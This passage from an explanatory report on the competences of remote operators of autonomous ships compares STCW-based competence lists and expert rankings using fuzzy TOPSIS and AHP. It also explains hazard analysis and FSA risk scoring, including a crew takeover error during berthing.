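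*A conceptual model of autonomous ship remote operators' competency* (Kuntasa and Lirn, 2024) leaves non-technical skills out of its list, on the grounds that people can develop technical skills quickly and assessors can observe and measure them. That is a reason to test technical skills first, but communication is no less necessary.

### What carries over and what may become redundant

Jung and colleagues reviewed five STCW tables and judged almost everything in them necessary for remote operators. For watchkeeping deck officers they kept the collision rules, radar, electronic charts, weather, English, manoeuvring, stability and cargo care. The only outright exception was celestial navigation, which means fixing the ship's position by the sun and stars. An operator ashore cannot take the necessary sextant sights from the ship.

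Other exceptions depend on the ship:

- Medical and personal-safety skills fall away if nobody is on board, but the team expected maintenance crews or other people to be there for some years.
- Magnetic compasses may disappear from MASS, and with them the skill of correcting their errors.
- Engineers may no longer need to know steam and gas turbines.
- Practical repair with hand tools matters less ashore, although engineers still need to know how to do a repair so that they can judge one done by others.

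Yoshida and colleagues used a different test for redundancy, marking an STCW item for possible removal if a remote operator lacked the information to perform it. This test needs care because a skill can become impossible while the hazard it addresses remains. Removing the skill from the syllabus then leaves the hazard uncovered, and some sensor or procedure has to replace the skill.

They also found items that might need strengthening, including electronic position-fixing, radar, electronic charts, watchkeeping and teamwork. A familiar heading can therefore cover a new requirement. "Use of radar", for example, is a different task for someone who cannot compare the screen with the view outside.

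### How CMOROC arrived at its roles and modules

The CMOROC team began with three types of ship: a small container ship on short sea routes, a ferry for passengers and vehicles on a one-hour passage, and a bulk carrier on long voyages. They assumed that people ashore would control each ship, with or without a crew on board.

They then divided the work into 14 main processes. Six are core processes: voyage planning and control, cargo, navigation, engineering, maintenance, and malfunctions and emergencies. Four cover management, such as risk and quality, and four cover support, such as legal matters and automation systems. EMSA's *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, a short graphic version of the results, reports totals of 38 process descriptions with competence requirements, five roles and 18 training modules. More than 40 experts took part in workshops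 and interviews.

Each process description records what starts the task, who carries it out, what equipment and information they need, and which competences it requires. This is more useful than a list of competences alone, because an assessor can trace each competence back to a piece of work. The main result is that the type of ship makes little difference to what operators must be able to do. It mostly affects how often they do each task and how many operators the ROC needs.

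| Role | Main work | Previous qualification proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | Monitors navigation of one or more ships and starts countermeasures | STCW certificate for a navigational watch |
| Senior navigator | Takes direct control, for example when berthing; may serve as fleet supervisor | STCW certificate as chief mate or master |
| Engineer | Monitors machinery and technical systems | STCW certificate for an engineering watch |
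| Senior engineer | Analyses failures and coordinates maintenance | STCW certificate as second or chief engineer |
| System administrator | Keeps networks, data and communications working | Electro-technical officer, or a suitable education in computing or electrical engineering |

The smallest ROC in this model has four people: a fleet supervisor, a senior navigator, a senior engineer and a system administrator. Senior staff can cover the junior roles when the workload allows.

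Ten of the modules belong to a basic programme and eight to an advanced one. A navigator would take seven basic modules. Three of these are common to all the basic roles and cover MASS operations, safety and security, and management. Another three cover navigation, monitoring, and cargo and mission operations. The last is in-service training in a ROC and on board. The basic course lasts 15 weeks, followed by 15 weeks in service. The advanced programme adds another 15 weeks of courses and eight weeks in service. The team proposed these for discussion and acknowledged that too little is known about future ships to write final guidelines.

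The analysis began with the tasks of conventional crews, which probably made it more likely to conclude that operators need those crews' skills. To check the processes, one researcher visited a conventional ferry and another sailed on a conventional bulk carrier. The container ship was not available, so the team reconstructed its work with an experienced officer. The team also added new tasks for monitoring and adjusting automation, but derived these from the literature and an internal workshop, without observing a working ROC for cargo ships.

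### Comparing the lists

Kuntasa and Lirn identified 45 competencies for ships with a crew on board. They drew on 22 articles, documents from the IMO, classification societies (which set technical standards for ships) and technology companies, and interviews with 16 experts. Nine of the competencies concern navigation, two concern cargo, eight concern the operation of the ship and care for people, and 26 concern information technology.

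The first three groups contain 19 competences, the same number as the STCW table for watchkeeping deck officers, and are divided in the same way. The list therefore appears to be the whole existing table plus 26 additions. Information technology makes up 58% of the entries, but this percentage, like a count of papers, is a poor guide to teaching hours. One STCW entry, "Maintain a safe navigational watch", covers a large part of an officer's job.

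Another group of researchers turned the 66 KUP items in the STCW table into a questionnaire about navigators on remotely controlled ships with a crew on board, and received 109 usable responses from seafarers and others in the industry. Respondents rated each item from 1 (extremely important) to 5 (not at all important), and 28 items had an average score below 2. The two rated most important were protecting passengers in an emergency (1.48) and taking the first actions after a collision or grounding (1.51).

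The survey results do not support the researchers' conclusion that respondents considered 26 items less relevant. The researchers used factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to rate similarly, and removed items that did not fit any group. The 11 groups they kept contain 40 of the 66 items, so the other 26 are the ones they removed. But an item can be important without fitting a group. They removed the item on protecting passengers, for example, although it had the best rating of all. The survey therefore does not justify cutting the 26 items from a syllabus.

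| Study | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Process analysis, two ship visits, more than 40 experts | Nearly all STCW competences remain, with additions for five roles |
| Kuntasa and Lirn | Articles, industry documents, 16 experts | 19 existing competencies and 26 in information technology |
| Emad and Ghosh | 37 interviews | Seafaring training first, then technology, communication, problem-solving and leadership |
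| Survey of STCW items | 109 questionnaires | 28 of 66 items rated highly; emergency response at the top |

The four sources agree that existing seafaring knowledge remains the base. They differ more on what to add, partly because they covered different jobs. The survey covered navigators, while Emad and Ghosh asked about shore-based operators in general and heard from engineers as well as deck officers. Written answers to the survey also suggested that navigators might take on engine-room knowledge. The experts consulted for CMOROC wanted to keep navigation and engineering as separate professions for now, because one person doing both would know each less well.

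### Do operators need programming or data science?

Some survey respondents wrote that future navigators would need elementary coding and an understanding of machine-learning algorithms, because ships would carry many intelligent decision-support systems. The researchers do not report how many. Emad and Ghosh interviewed an engineer with 12 years at sea who wanted marine engineers to study more electronics in the short term, and artificial intelligence and machine learning later. Regulators also mentioned machine learning and data analytics. Kuntasa and Lirn include big data and artificial intelligence in their list of general IT competencies because the control centre uses these technologies.

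A navigator should know when an object-recognition system tends to miss things but need not be able to train one, in the same way that officers use radar safely without being able to design its signal processing. They do need to know that rain can hide a small boat from radar. An educator interviewed by Emad and Ghosh made a similar distinction about machinery and its software, saying that the training need is "how to operate, not how to repair", although it includes basic troubleshooting.

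Jung and colleagues give the most specific answer. They grade competences on a six-step scale, from remembering facts to creating something new. None of their roles requires the top step, because they do not expect operators to develop new applications. The system administrator is mainly responsible for software updates, networks and data storage, with help from outside specialists where necessary. Senior navigators and engineers analyse voyage data to improve performance, which they can do off watch.

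None of these studies describes harm caused by an operator's inability to program. An operator who could change the navigation software during a watch might add a hazard, since nobody would have tested the change. For navigators, the evidence supports training in the behaviour and limits of the particular system they use. A general programming course would need a better justification than those offered so far.

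### Does a remote operator need to have been to sea?

Most of the people asked think operators should have a seafaring background. Seafarers, educators, regulators and business representatives all held this view in interviews by Emad and Ghosh. One master mariner wanted a master's licence as the minimum, because operators have to know when to take over. Another suggested a "smart ship" licence on top of the traditional one. *Technology and training* (Kennard, Zhang and Rajagopal, 2022), which used interviews and a questionnaire for deck officers, also concluded that operators need seafaring experience, together with situational awareness and safety awareness.

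The argument for seagoing experience is more persuasive than the number of people who make it. An experienced officer has seen how ships behave in wind and current, how fishing boats depart from the expected pattern, and how small problems grow. That experience may help the officer infer what the screen doesn't show. It also helps in talking to crews on other ships, because the operator can picture what they are dealing with.

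This literature offers less support for the opposing view, that operators do not always need a seafaring background or a senior officer's expertise. Saha (2021, cited by Kuntasa and Lirn) held that remote operators need to understand the fundamentals of running a ship but do not need the expertise of a master or chief engineer. Emad and Ghosh cite two earlier groups of researchers who expected operators to come from both seafaring and other backgrounds. The CMOROC team accepted system administrators without maritime training and thought administrations could set lower requirements for operators of MASS under 30 metres.

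Another reason to doubt that sea time transfers fully is that officers learn at sea to respond to movement, sound and the view outside, which are missing ashore. An officer who relies on these cues may have to unlearn some habits. Simulator studies that compare experienced and inexperienced operators offer direct evidence on whether experience helps more than it hinders.

The people interviewed also have a stake in the answer. Twelve of the 37 were serving seafarers, six taught at maritime colleges, and none was listed as a remote operator. Some seafarers feared losing their jobs, and Emad and Ghosh remark that reserving shore posts for former seafarers could provide work for those made redundant. Kennard and colleagues also found many deck officers worried about their jobs. The interviewees may still be right, but agreement among people who hold a qualification is limited evidence that others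 need it. Companies that would like to recruit more widely have a stake too.

Much of the dispute comes from treating a licence as one thing, when a deck officer's certificate combines a tested syllabus with a period of service at sea. The CMOROC process analysis gives reasonable support for most of the syllabus because it connects the items to tasks. It does not compare people who learned the syllabus at sea with people who learned it in a simulator, so it offers no comparable support for the sea time. Sea time may also become harder to get, because ships with smaller crews have fewer places for trainees.

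The level of licence is a separate issue. That master mariner proposed a master's licence for everyone, which would be excessive for a navigator who monitors ships and calls a senior colleague when something goes wrong. The requirement is easier to defend for someone who will berth a ferry full of passengers by remote control. Legal requirements differ between countries and schemes, but an assessor can still ask what time at sea should have taught a particular operator and look for evidence that they learned it.

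## Ranking skills by expert judgement

A training designer with 15 weeks of course time and eleven groups of skills to teach has to decide which groups get the most attention. To help with this, several teams have used expert judgement to rank the skills. Belabyad and colleagues used fuzzy TOPSIS, and a Korean study of remote operators used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). In both methods, experts make many small judgements and a calculation turns them into a ranking. Anyone can check the calculation, but the ranking is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the question the experts answered and how much they knew about it.

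### How fuzzy TOPSIS works

TOPSIS stands for "Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution". It scores each option by its distance from an imaginary best option and an imaginary worst one. In the fuzzy version, experts answer in words such as "good", and each word stands for a range of numbers because people don't all mean exactly the same thing by it.

In the survey by Belabyad and colleagues, respondents rated each skill group on four criteria and also rated how important each criterion was. The steps below follow one rating, for operational skills on the criterion of regulatory compliance:

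1. Turn each word into a triangular fuzzy number, which has a lowest, a most plausible and a highest value. "Medium good" becomes (5, 7, 9), "good" becomes (7, 9, 10) and "very good" becomes (9, 10, 10).
2. Average each of the three values over all respondents. The result here is (6.4, 8.1, 9.1).
3. Normalise, which means dividing by the highest upper value that any skill reached on this criterion. That value is 9.2, so the rating becomes (0.696, 0.880, 0.989).
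4. Multiply by the weight of the criterion, which is also a fuzzy number. With a weight of (0.71, 0.87, 0.94), the result is (0.494, 0.766, 0.930).
5. Measure the distance to the best point (1, 1, 1) and to the worst point (0, 0, 0). Each distance is the square root of the average squared difference. The distance to the best point is √{[(1 − 0.494)² + (1 − 0.766)² + (1 − 0.930)²] ÷ 3} = 0.32, and the distance to the worst is 0.75.
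6. Add up the distances for all four criteria. For operational skills, the totals are d+ = 1.35 from the best point and d− = 2.98 from the worst.

The final score is the closeness:

closeness = d− ÷ (d+ + d−)

A skill at the best point would score 1 and a skill at the worst point 0. The *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) sets out the general method, which also allows for cost criteria, on which a lower value is better. All four criteria in the expert survey are benefit criteria, on which a higher value is better.

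### The survey of 174 people

Belabyad and colleagues received 178 responses and left out four that were incomplete or extreme. The remaining 174 respondents included 62 professional seafarers, 55 people from universities and training institutes, and 30 from shipping companies. Seventy per cent had worked at sea. The eleven skill groups came from the team's systematic literature review, covered in an earlier section.

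The table gives the published distances in the published order. The closeness scores are recalculated from them to three decimal places.

| Skill group | d+ | d− | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational skills | 1.35 | 2.98 | 0.688 |
| Digital skills | 1.35 | 2.97 | 0.688 |
| Maritime competency | 1.36 | 2.98 | 0.687 |
| Automation and systems | 1.38 | 2.94 | 0.681 |
| Technical proficiency | 1.40 | 2.92 | 0.676 |
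| Communication and collaboration | 1.40 | 2.90 | 0.674 |
| Emergency and safety management | 1.44 | 2.87 | 0.666 |
| Adaptability and flexibility | 1.49 | 2.82 | 0.654 |
| Leadership and influence | 1.52 | 2.79 | 0.647 |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 1.51 | 2.78 | 0.648 |
| Critical thinking | 1.55 | 2.74 | 0.639 |

Three of these scores, written out, are:

- Operational skills: 2.98 ÷ (1.35 + 2.98) = 0.688
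- Communication: 2.90 ÷ (1.40 + 2.90) = 0.674
- Critical thinking: 2.74 ÷ (1.55 + 2.74) = 0.639

The original table rounds most scores to two decimals but prints communication as 0.7, which makes this sixth-ranked skill look like the highest. The published distances also put decision-making very slightly ahead of leadership, although the published ranking places leadership higher. Rounding may explain the discrepancy, but the two skills are very close.

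The scores of the first and last groups differ by only 0.049. If a list contained one skill that everyone rated "very good" on all four criteria and another that everyone rated "very poor", these weights would give them scores of about 0.78 and 0.05. All eleven groups therefore fall within about 7% of the possible range.

The middle values of the ratings, averaged over the four criteria, are 7.25 for critical thinking and 8.0 for operational skills, a difference of less than half the step between "medium good" and "good". Digital skills and maritime competency also average 8.0, so the top three differ only through small effects of weighting and normalisation.

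Belabyad and colleagues do not publish how much individual answers varied. If answers typically differed from the average by one verbal grade, or about 2 points, the standard error of an average over 174 people would be 2 ÷ √174, or about 0.15 points. On that assumption, the survey can distinguish skills at the top of the list from those at the bottom, but it cannot reliably rank first place above third.

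### What the scores measure

The criteria were regulatory compliance, ease of integration into training, training feasibility (including cost) and ease of assessment. Respondents weighted them almost equally, between 24.0% and 25.4%. Three of the four concern how convenient a skill is to teach or test, and none measures how often a failure of the skill would cause harm or how bad the harm would be.

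Maritime competency should do well on these criteria even if a remote operator rarely needs it, because colleges already teach much of it and examiners know how to test it. Critical thinking came last, but it had the lowest ratings for ease of integration and feasibility, so its rank may show only that it is hard to fit into a course. Belabyad and colleagues describe the top three as the most crucial skills for operating MASS, which is a stronger claim than these criteria support.

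Another weakness is the respondents' limited knowledge of autonomous shipping technologies. Of the 174 respondents, 100 were either not familiar with them (25%) or only slightly familiar (33%). Just 36 considered themselves very or extremely familiar. The team compared people with sea experience, academics and non-academics, and found the same top three skills in each group, though in different orders. A separate ranking by the 36 would have been more useful, because it could have shown whether knowledge of the technology changes the ranking.

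To test the result, the team ran the same ratings through other ranking methods and another form of normalisation. All five calculations put operational skills first and critical thinking last. Digital skills and maritime competency swapped second and third place in two of them, and leadership and decision-making swapped places in one. The ranking therefore changes little with the method, but every calculation used the same 174 sets of opinions, so their agreement cannot show that respondents judged the skills correctly.

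Belabyad and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on participants' subjective ratings and that the sample may not represent the industry. They add that respondents seemed to be thinking mainly of ships with seafarers still on board. They suggest that people who work only in a ROC might need much less seamanship, and they recommend a separate survey about those operators.

### How the analytic hierarchy process works

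In AHP, an expert compares two skills at a time and states how many times more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). If skill A scores 3 against skill B, B automatically scores 1/3 against A. Comparing n skills takes n(n − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, so five skills need 10 and eleven need 55.

The answers form a square table, or matrix, from which the analyst calculates weights that add up to 1. The standard method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of weights that best fits the comparisons by one mathematical criterion. Dividing each entry by its column total and then averaging each row gives a close approximation.

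Kuzu and Taç print every judgement in *AHP-Based Evaluation of Core Non-Technical Skills for Seafarers in Maritime Operations*, which makes the method easy to follow. Eight experts compared five skills. The values in the row for situational awareness, each divided by its column total, are 0.33, 0.30, 0.37, 0.54 and 0.23. Their average is 0.35, so situational awareness has a weight of 35%. Decision-making follows with 24%, leadership with 21%, teamwork with 13% and communication with 7%.

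People who make many separate comparisons can contradict themselves. If A is twice as important as B, and B three times as important as C, then A should be six times as important as C. AHP measures departures from this rule with two figures:

consistency index = (λmax − n) ÷ (n − 1)

consistency ratio = consistency index ÷ random index

Here λmax is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which equals n when the answers are perfectly consistent and is otherwise larger. The random index is the average consistency index of randomly filled matrices. *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026) gives it as 1.12 for five items and 1.51 for eleven. Kuzu and Taç found λmax = 5.199, so the consistency index is 0.199 ÷ 4 = 0.050 and the consistency ratio is 0.050 ÷ 1.12 = 0.044. Analysts usually accept a ratio of up to 0.1.

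Kuzu and Taç checked the consistency of the averaged answers, but averaging can hide contradictions. Their second expert rated situational awareness four times as important as decision-making, and decision-making twice as important as communication, but then rated communication twice as important as situational awareness. The first two ratings imply that situational awareness is more important than communication, so the third contradicts them. The consistency ratio for that expert's ten answers alone is about 0.5, five times the usual limit. The first expert's answers contain the same kind of contradiction.

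The averaging method also affected the weights. The arithmetic mean of the eight comparisons of teamwork with leadership is 0.61, which makes leadership about 1.6 times as important as teamwork. If the experts had made the same judgements but compared leadership with teamwork, the arithmetic mean would have made leadership about 3.1 times as important. A geometric mean (the eighth root of the product of the eight answers) gives about 2.4 in either direction and is the better choice for ratios.

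The usual limit also has a weak basis. Obata and Shiraishi write that Thomas Saaty, who developed AHP, had no theoretical basis for the original threshold of 0.1, and that it remains unclear whether the same ratio means the same thing for matrices of different sizes. Random answers can also pass a consistency test. *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties* (Rutka and Smarzewski, 2026) gives a formula for a different inconsistency index, which implies that about 5% of random three-item matrices fall below 0.1 when the entries are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An expert with a good ratio can still be wrong, because the ratio measures only whether the expert's answers agree with each other.

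### The Korean study of remote operators

Kim (2024) applied the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) to the remote operator's job in *A Fundamental Study of the Sustainable Key Competencies for Remote Operators*. Thirteen experts started with the 66 knowledge, understanding and proficiency (KUP) items for watchkeeping deck officers, and each named the ten that a remote operator needs most. Using the Delphi method, they reduced the list to 11 factors over three rounds of anonymous questions.

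The people who then compared the factors had all completed a simulator course in remote operation at the Korea Institute of Maritime and Fisheries Technology. Kim excluded 19 of the 42 respondents (45%) because their answers were too inconsistent, even though the study accepted a consistency ratio of up to 0.2, twice the usual limit. Some may have grown tired, as each had 55 comparisons to make. Only six of the remaining 23 held a certificate of competency.

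| Factor (six of the eleven) | All 23 | 6 with a certificate | 17 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining seaworthiness | 0.154 | 0.159 | 0.150 |
| Use of navigational instruments | 0.149 | 0.117 | 0.160 |
| Use of weather information | 0.118 | 0.080 | 0.135 |
| Communication | 0.107 | 0.081 | 0.116 |
| Damage control | 0.092 | 0.139 | 0.078 |
| Emergency response | 0.059 | 0.074 | 0.053 |

If all the factors were equally important, each would have a weight of 0.091. The largest weight is about three times the smallest, which is 0.050 for pollution prevention. The scale differs from that of the 174-person survey, so the larger differences here don't necessarily mean a clearer result. In AHP, experts judge ratios directly, while the survey's closeness scores come from separate ratings that can all be high.

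Certificate holders ranked damage control second, and the others ranked it sixth. Kim concludes that experience at sea changes what people consider important. This is plausible, but the groups are small and Kim reports no statistical test. If one person changes a single comparison from 1 to 9, the group's geometric mean for that pair rises by 44% in a group of six and by 14% in a group of 17.

The simulator course may also have changed opinions. Before it, participants considered the use of navigational instruments most important. Afterwards they chose seaworthiness, explaining that an operator has to diagnose the ship's condition accurately from a remote location. If a short course can change what participants rank first, the views of people who have never tried remote operation, probably including many of the 174 in the other survey, deserve less confidence. Kim did not test whether participants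 who changed their minds also performed better.

The highest-ranked factor, "maintaining seaworthiness", is hard to interpret because Kim describes it in two ways. Kim first describes it as detailed knowledge of ship handling, including turning, stopping distance and stability, but a note to the results defines seaworthiness as the ship's physical, technical and operational fitness to sail. An examiner would test the two with quite different exercises.

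Kim suggests using the results to divide up training time. In a 15-week course, damage control would get 2.1 weeks using the weights from certificate holders and 1.2 weeks using those from the other participants. Neither figure accounts for what trainees already know or how long the subject takes to learn. Kim also cautions that the training facility dates from 2020 and cannot fully represent current remote operation.

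### Why the orders differ

Karatuğ (2025), in *An evaluation of future skills required for smart ships' efficient operations*, used a method called DEMATEL, in which six experts judged how strongly each of 26 skills influences the others. A skill's "prominence" combines the influence it gives and receives. Cognitive skills ranked as the most critical of four categories.

| Study | People whose judgements count | What they judged | First | Last |
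|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belabyad and colleagues | 174 | Compliance and ease of training and testing | Operational skills | Critical thinking |
| Kim | 23 | Relative importance for remote operators | Maintaining seaworthiness | Pollution prevention |
| Kuzu and Taç | 8 | Relative importance of five non-technical skills on board | Situational awareness | Communication |
| Karatuğ | 6 | Influence among skills on smart ships | Cognitive skills | Not given in the summary of results |

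Critical thinking comes last in one study, while the category it would normally belong to comes first in another. The two groups of experts could still agree completely, because critical thinking may affect almost everything an operator does, and so have high prominence, yet be difficult to teach and examine.

A ranking also depends on the list the experts start from. Kim's experts chose from existing STCW items, so they could not choose cloud computing or data analysis. Kim's 11 factors also had no separate entry for cyber security, which the 174 respondents rated as part of digital skills. The absence of these skills from Kim's ranking is not evidence that operators don't need them.

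Studies can use the word "communication" for different skills. It came sixth in the 174-person survey, where it meant teamwork and sharing information, and fourth in Kim's study, where it meant reporting to traffic services and using signal codes. Kuzu and Taç's eight experts gave it a weight of 7%, the lowest of their five skills, although an earlier study they cite had found it the most vital soft skill. Kuzu and Taç call for larger and more varied panels, and point out that accident research has consistently linked communication breakdowns to accidents at sea. Those accidents involved conventional ships, but they are still a reason not to cut communication training on the basis of this low weight.

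### When a ranking is still useful

Accident records cannot yet replace expert opinion, because so few uncrewed ships are at sea that there may be no accident involving a particular skill. Colleges still have to write courses, and regulators standards, before enough evidence exists. A published survey of experts at least lets others see the criteria and weights and recalculate the result, which they cannot do with one designer's private judgement.

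A designer can reasonably use such a survey to find omissions and see where experts disagree, but needs stronger evidence to set pass marks or cut subjects. A low score for ease of assessment might even be a reason to spend more on a better test.

A more useful survey would describe a specific ship, its mode of operation and the operator's tasks, and would have respondents judge separately how much harm a failure could do and how hard the skill is to teach. It would include people who have worked in a ROC and report how widely answers varied. Expert panels that score hazards, covered in a later section, still rely on opinion, but they assess harm directly.

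## Finding and scoring the hazards that depend on the operator

A hazard panel has to state what could go wrong on a particular ship, how often, and how bad it would be. The most complete method for autonomous ships comes from the MEGURI2040 trials in Japan. According to the National Maritime Research Institute's *自動運航船のリスク解析手順書の紹介* (2025), when the programme began in 2020, IMO and several countries and classification societies already required developers to deal with risk but gave them little guidance on how. Researchers helping the trial teams with their analyses therefore wrote a common method, the Japan Ship Technology Research Association and National Maritime Research Institute's *Risk analysis procedure for MASS*. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) has since adopted it as the basis for risk assessment in a working-group paper, *リスクアセスメントの実施手順*.

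The scoring comes from Formal Safety Assessment (FSA), which IMO uses to decide whether a new safety rule is worth having. An FSA has five steps: identify hazards, analyse the risks, find ways to control them, compare costs with benefits, and make recommendations. Britain proposed FSA in 1993 and IMO approved guidelines in 2002, according to *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). None of the FSA studies on IACS's list concerns autonomous ships, so assessors won't find a ready-made model of a takeover there.

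Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024) warns against treating FSA as a risk assessment technique. FSA is a way of using risk assessment to write rules for a class of ships. An assessor of operators usually considers one ship and one automated system, and takes only the scales and risk bands from FSA.

### Describing the operation

The panel has to agree on what it is assessing. Itoh (2026), in *Methods and Concepts for Risk Assessment of Autonomous Ships*, reports that people involved in real projects understood "uncrewed ship" differently. The project team therefore writes down the concept of operations, the functions of the automation, its internal workings, the division of tasks, and the operational design domain before the review.

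One of the examples in the MEGURI2040 procedure is a coastal ferry of 199 gross tonnage, 45 metres long, with a crew on board and no remote control. The system detects other ships and floating objects, works out an action plan, and waits for the crew to approve it. Its operational design domain includes these limits:

- up to eight ships within three nautical miles
- wind of 7 metres per second or less, waves of 1.5 metres or less, and visibility of at least 500 metres
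- no obstacles that the system cannot detect, and no ships without an automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's identity and position
- all necessary equipment running normally, and no emergency such as a fire or a person overboard

The system checks whether the ship is still within these limits. If it is not, an alarm sounds and the crew switch to manual control. But the system cannot raise an alarm about an obstacle it cannot detect. The third limit therefore depends on the crew keeping a look-out, although it appears in a description of the machine. An assessor should ask, for every limit, who would notice if the ship exceeded it.

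The ferry's table for normal navigation has 11 tasks, and in eight of them the crew only watch a system do the work. In the other three, the crew approve the action plan, change the control mode when instructed, and force a change to manual control in an emergency. The emergency task is the only one with no automated system assigned to it, so if the crew fail to see that they need to take over, no system in the table will do it for them.

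### Listing what differs from a conventional ship

The panel assumes that conventional ships are already safe enough, so it analyses only the parts and operations that differ from those of a conventional ship. Itoh looks for three kinds of difference: functions the automation adds, such as perception and decision-making; operations it changes, such as monitoring; and new conditions for using the system and handing over control.

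This saves a lot of time because much of the ship stays the same, but a team may list the new equipment and forget what the ship has lost. Heavy weather, for example, is an old hazard that changes when the operator is ashore and cannot feel the ship roll. For a ROC, the list should include the sights, sounds and movements the operator no longer has, as well as the repairs and checks that nobody is on board to carry out.

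### Holding the hazard review

The usual method is SWIFT, the Structured What-If Technique. A facilitator takes designers, users and other experts through the voyage one phase at a time, such as berthing, harbour navigation, congested waters or open sea, and asks questions like "What if the operator presses the switch for manual control and the mode does not change?" The panel records each hazard on a worksheet, with its causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

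The checklist in the MEGURI2040 procedure includes many hazards that depend on people:

| Where the person is | Examples from the checklist |
|---|---|
| On board | Dozing off; not understanding an alarm; trusting the automation too much; accepting an unsuitable route; not noticing that the mode has not changed; being unable to respond when the ship leaves its operational design domain |
| Ashore | Falling asleep; leaving the position for too long; misinterpreting data; having too much or too little information; not recognising a frozen screen; handing over responsibility to another operator |
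| Either | Forgetting to update charts or software; entering the wrong voyage plan or collision-avoidance values; facing too many alarms with no order of priority |

The ministry's draft safety standards, which MLIT quotes, single out two hazards in the handover to a person: too little time to take over, and a slow response because the person is asleep or unwell. Training could help with some of this, but it can't do much about illness, and too little time is often a design fault.

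SWIFT is fairly easy to use and works even when the design is only a concept. But its results depend on who takes part, and the worksheet doesn't show the chain of events from hazard to harm. A panel can add a bow-tie diagram, which has the dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the safeguards on the lines between them. Other methods start from component failures or, as described in the next section, from the control actions of people and machines.

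The team goes through the process twice, once for the initial design and once for the detailed design. On the second pass, it checks that the designers have adopted the earlier recommendations and looks for hazards that became visible only once the equipment was chosen.

### Scoring frequency and severity

For each hazard, the panel chooses a frequency index (FI) and a severity index (SI). Each step up either scale is a tenfold increase. The MEGURI2040 procedure describes only levels 1, 3, 5 and 7 of the frequency scale in words, so the descriptions given below for the even levels come from the proposal by Germany and IACS.

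| FI | Events per ship-year | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | About once a month on one ship |
| 6 | 1 | Once a year on one ship |
| 5 | 0.1 | Once a year in a fleet of 10 ships |
| 4 | 0.01 | Once a year in a fleet of 100 |
| 3 | 0.001 | Once a year in a fleet of 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | Once a year in a fleet of 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | Once in the 20-year lifetime of a world fleet of 5,000 |

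Severity has a common unit, the equivalent fatality, so that panels can compare injuries with deaths.

| SI | Name | Effect on people | Effect on the ship | Equivalent fatalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | One injury, or only slight ones | Damage limited to some equipment | 0.01 |
| 2 | Significant | Several injuries, or serious ones | Damage that is not severe | 0.1 |
| 3 | Severe | One death, or several serious injuries | Severe damage | 1 |
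| 4 | Catastrophic | More than one death | Loss of the ship | 10 |

Oil spills have a separate scale with six levels. The tables are only examples, and the people involved have to agree on their own definitions before they score anything.

Risk is frequency multiplied by severity. The panel adds the indices because they are logarithms, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. With F for events per ship-year and S for equivalent fatalities per event:

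FI = 6 + log₁₀ F

SI = 3 + log₁₀ S

risk index (RI) = FI + SI = 9 + log₁₀ (F × S)

An event that happens once a year and does harm equal to 0.1 fatalities has a risk of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 equivalent fatalities per ship-year. Its risk index is 6 + 2 = 8, which equals 9 + log₁₀ 0.1. A risk index of 7 means a tenth of that risk.

Two different hazards can have the same risk index. Minor injuries once a year on every ship give 6 + 1 = 7, and an accident with multiple deaths once in 1,000 ship-years gives 3 + 4 = 7. Germany and IACS wanted the guidelines to warn against discarding catastrophic events just because they are rare, since there may be no historical data on them. An assessor who sorts a worksheet by risk index alone could easily give both hazards the same amount of training time, although practising for the second takes far more preparation.

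### The three risk bands

The panel then compares each risk index with criteria agreed beforehand. FSA divides risks into three bands:

- **Intolerable:** the owner must reduce the risk.
- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP):** the owner should consider further reduction and carry it out unless the cost or effort would be out of proportion to the benefit.
- **Broadly acceptable:** no further reduction is necessary.

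The boundaries between risk bands depend on how much risk the panel is willing to accept, so they can't be calculated. People who set them after seeing the scores may be tempted to put the limit of acceptable risk just above their own project's scores. The panel also needs to decide in advance how high a risk in the middle band may be before a safeguard becomes compulsory, and whether it will score the hazards again after adding safeguards.

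Owners can also argue that their ship is at least as safe as a conventional one. Itoh makes this comparison mainly with the frequency index, which works best when accidents involving either ship would have similar consequences. They are not always similar, because a collision may harm fewer people on a ship with nobody on board, but just as many on the other vessel.

### A takeover error at berthing

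In Itoh's one complete example, something goes wrong while an autonomous ship with a crew on board is berthing, and the crew have to take manual control.

| Worksheet entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Phase | Berthing and unberthing |
| Hazard | Error in an emergency manual takeover |
| Causes | Mode-switching failure; crew unfamiliar with switching; distraction or time pressure |
| Consequences | Abnormal approach to the berth, other ships or shallow water; collision, contact, grounding, capsizing or sinking |
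| Existing safeguards | Mode-switching manual; crew training |
| Score before | SI 2, FI 6, RI 8 |
| Recommended safeguard | Crew training method |
| Score after | SI 2, FI 5, RI 7 |
| Comment | Manage crew workload and staffing |

Without an established method for training the crew, the error happens once per ship-year, so the risk index is 2 for severity plus 6 for frequency, or 8. Under the criteria in this example, that is too high and the owner has to reduce it. With the training method in place, the frequency falls to once in ten ship-years. The severity stays the same because training does not make the impact with the quay any less severe. The new index is 2 + 5 = 7, which is in the ALARP band, so the owner should still consider reducing the risk further.

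The calculation is correct, but the severity input may be wrong. Itoh labels severity 2 "severe", while the procedure calls level 2 "significant" and level 3 "severe". The procedure's Japanese original, *自動運航船/無人運航船のリスク解析手順書*, uses the same order. If the panel meant a severe outcome, the risk index would be 9 before training and 8 afterwards, and training alone would no longer be enough.

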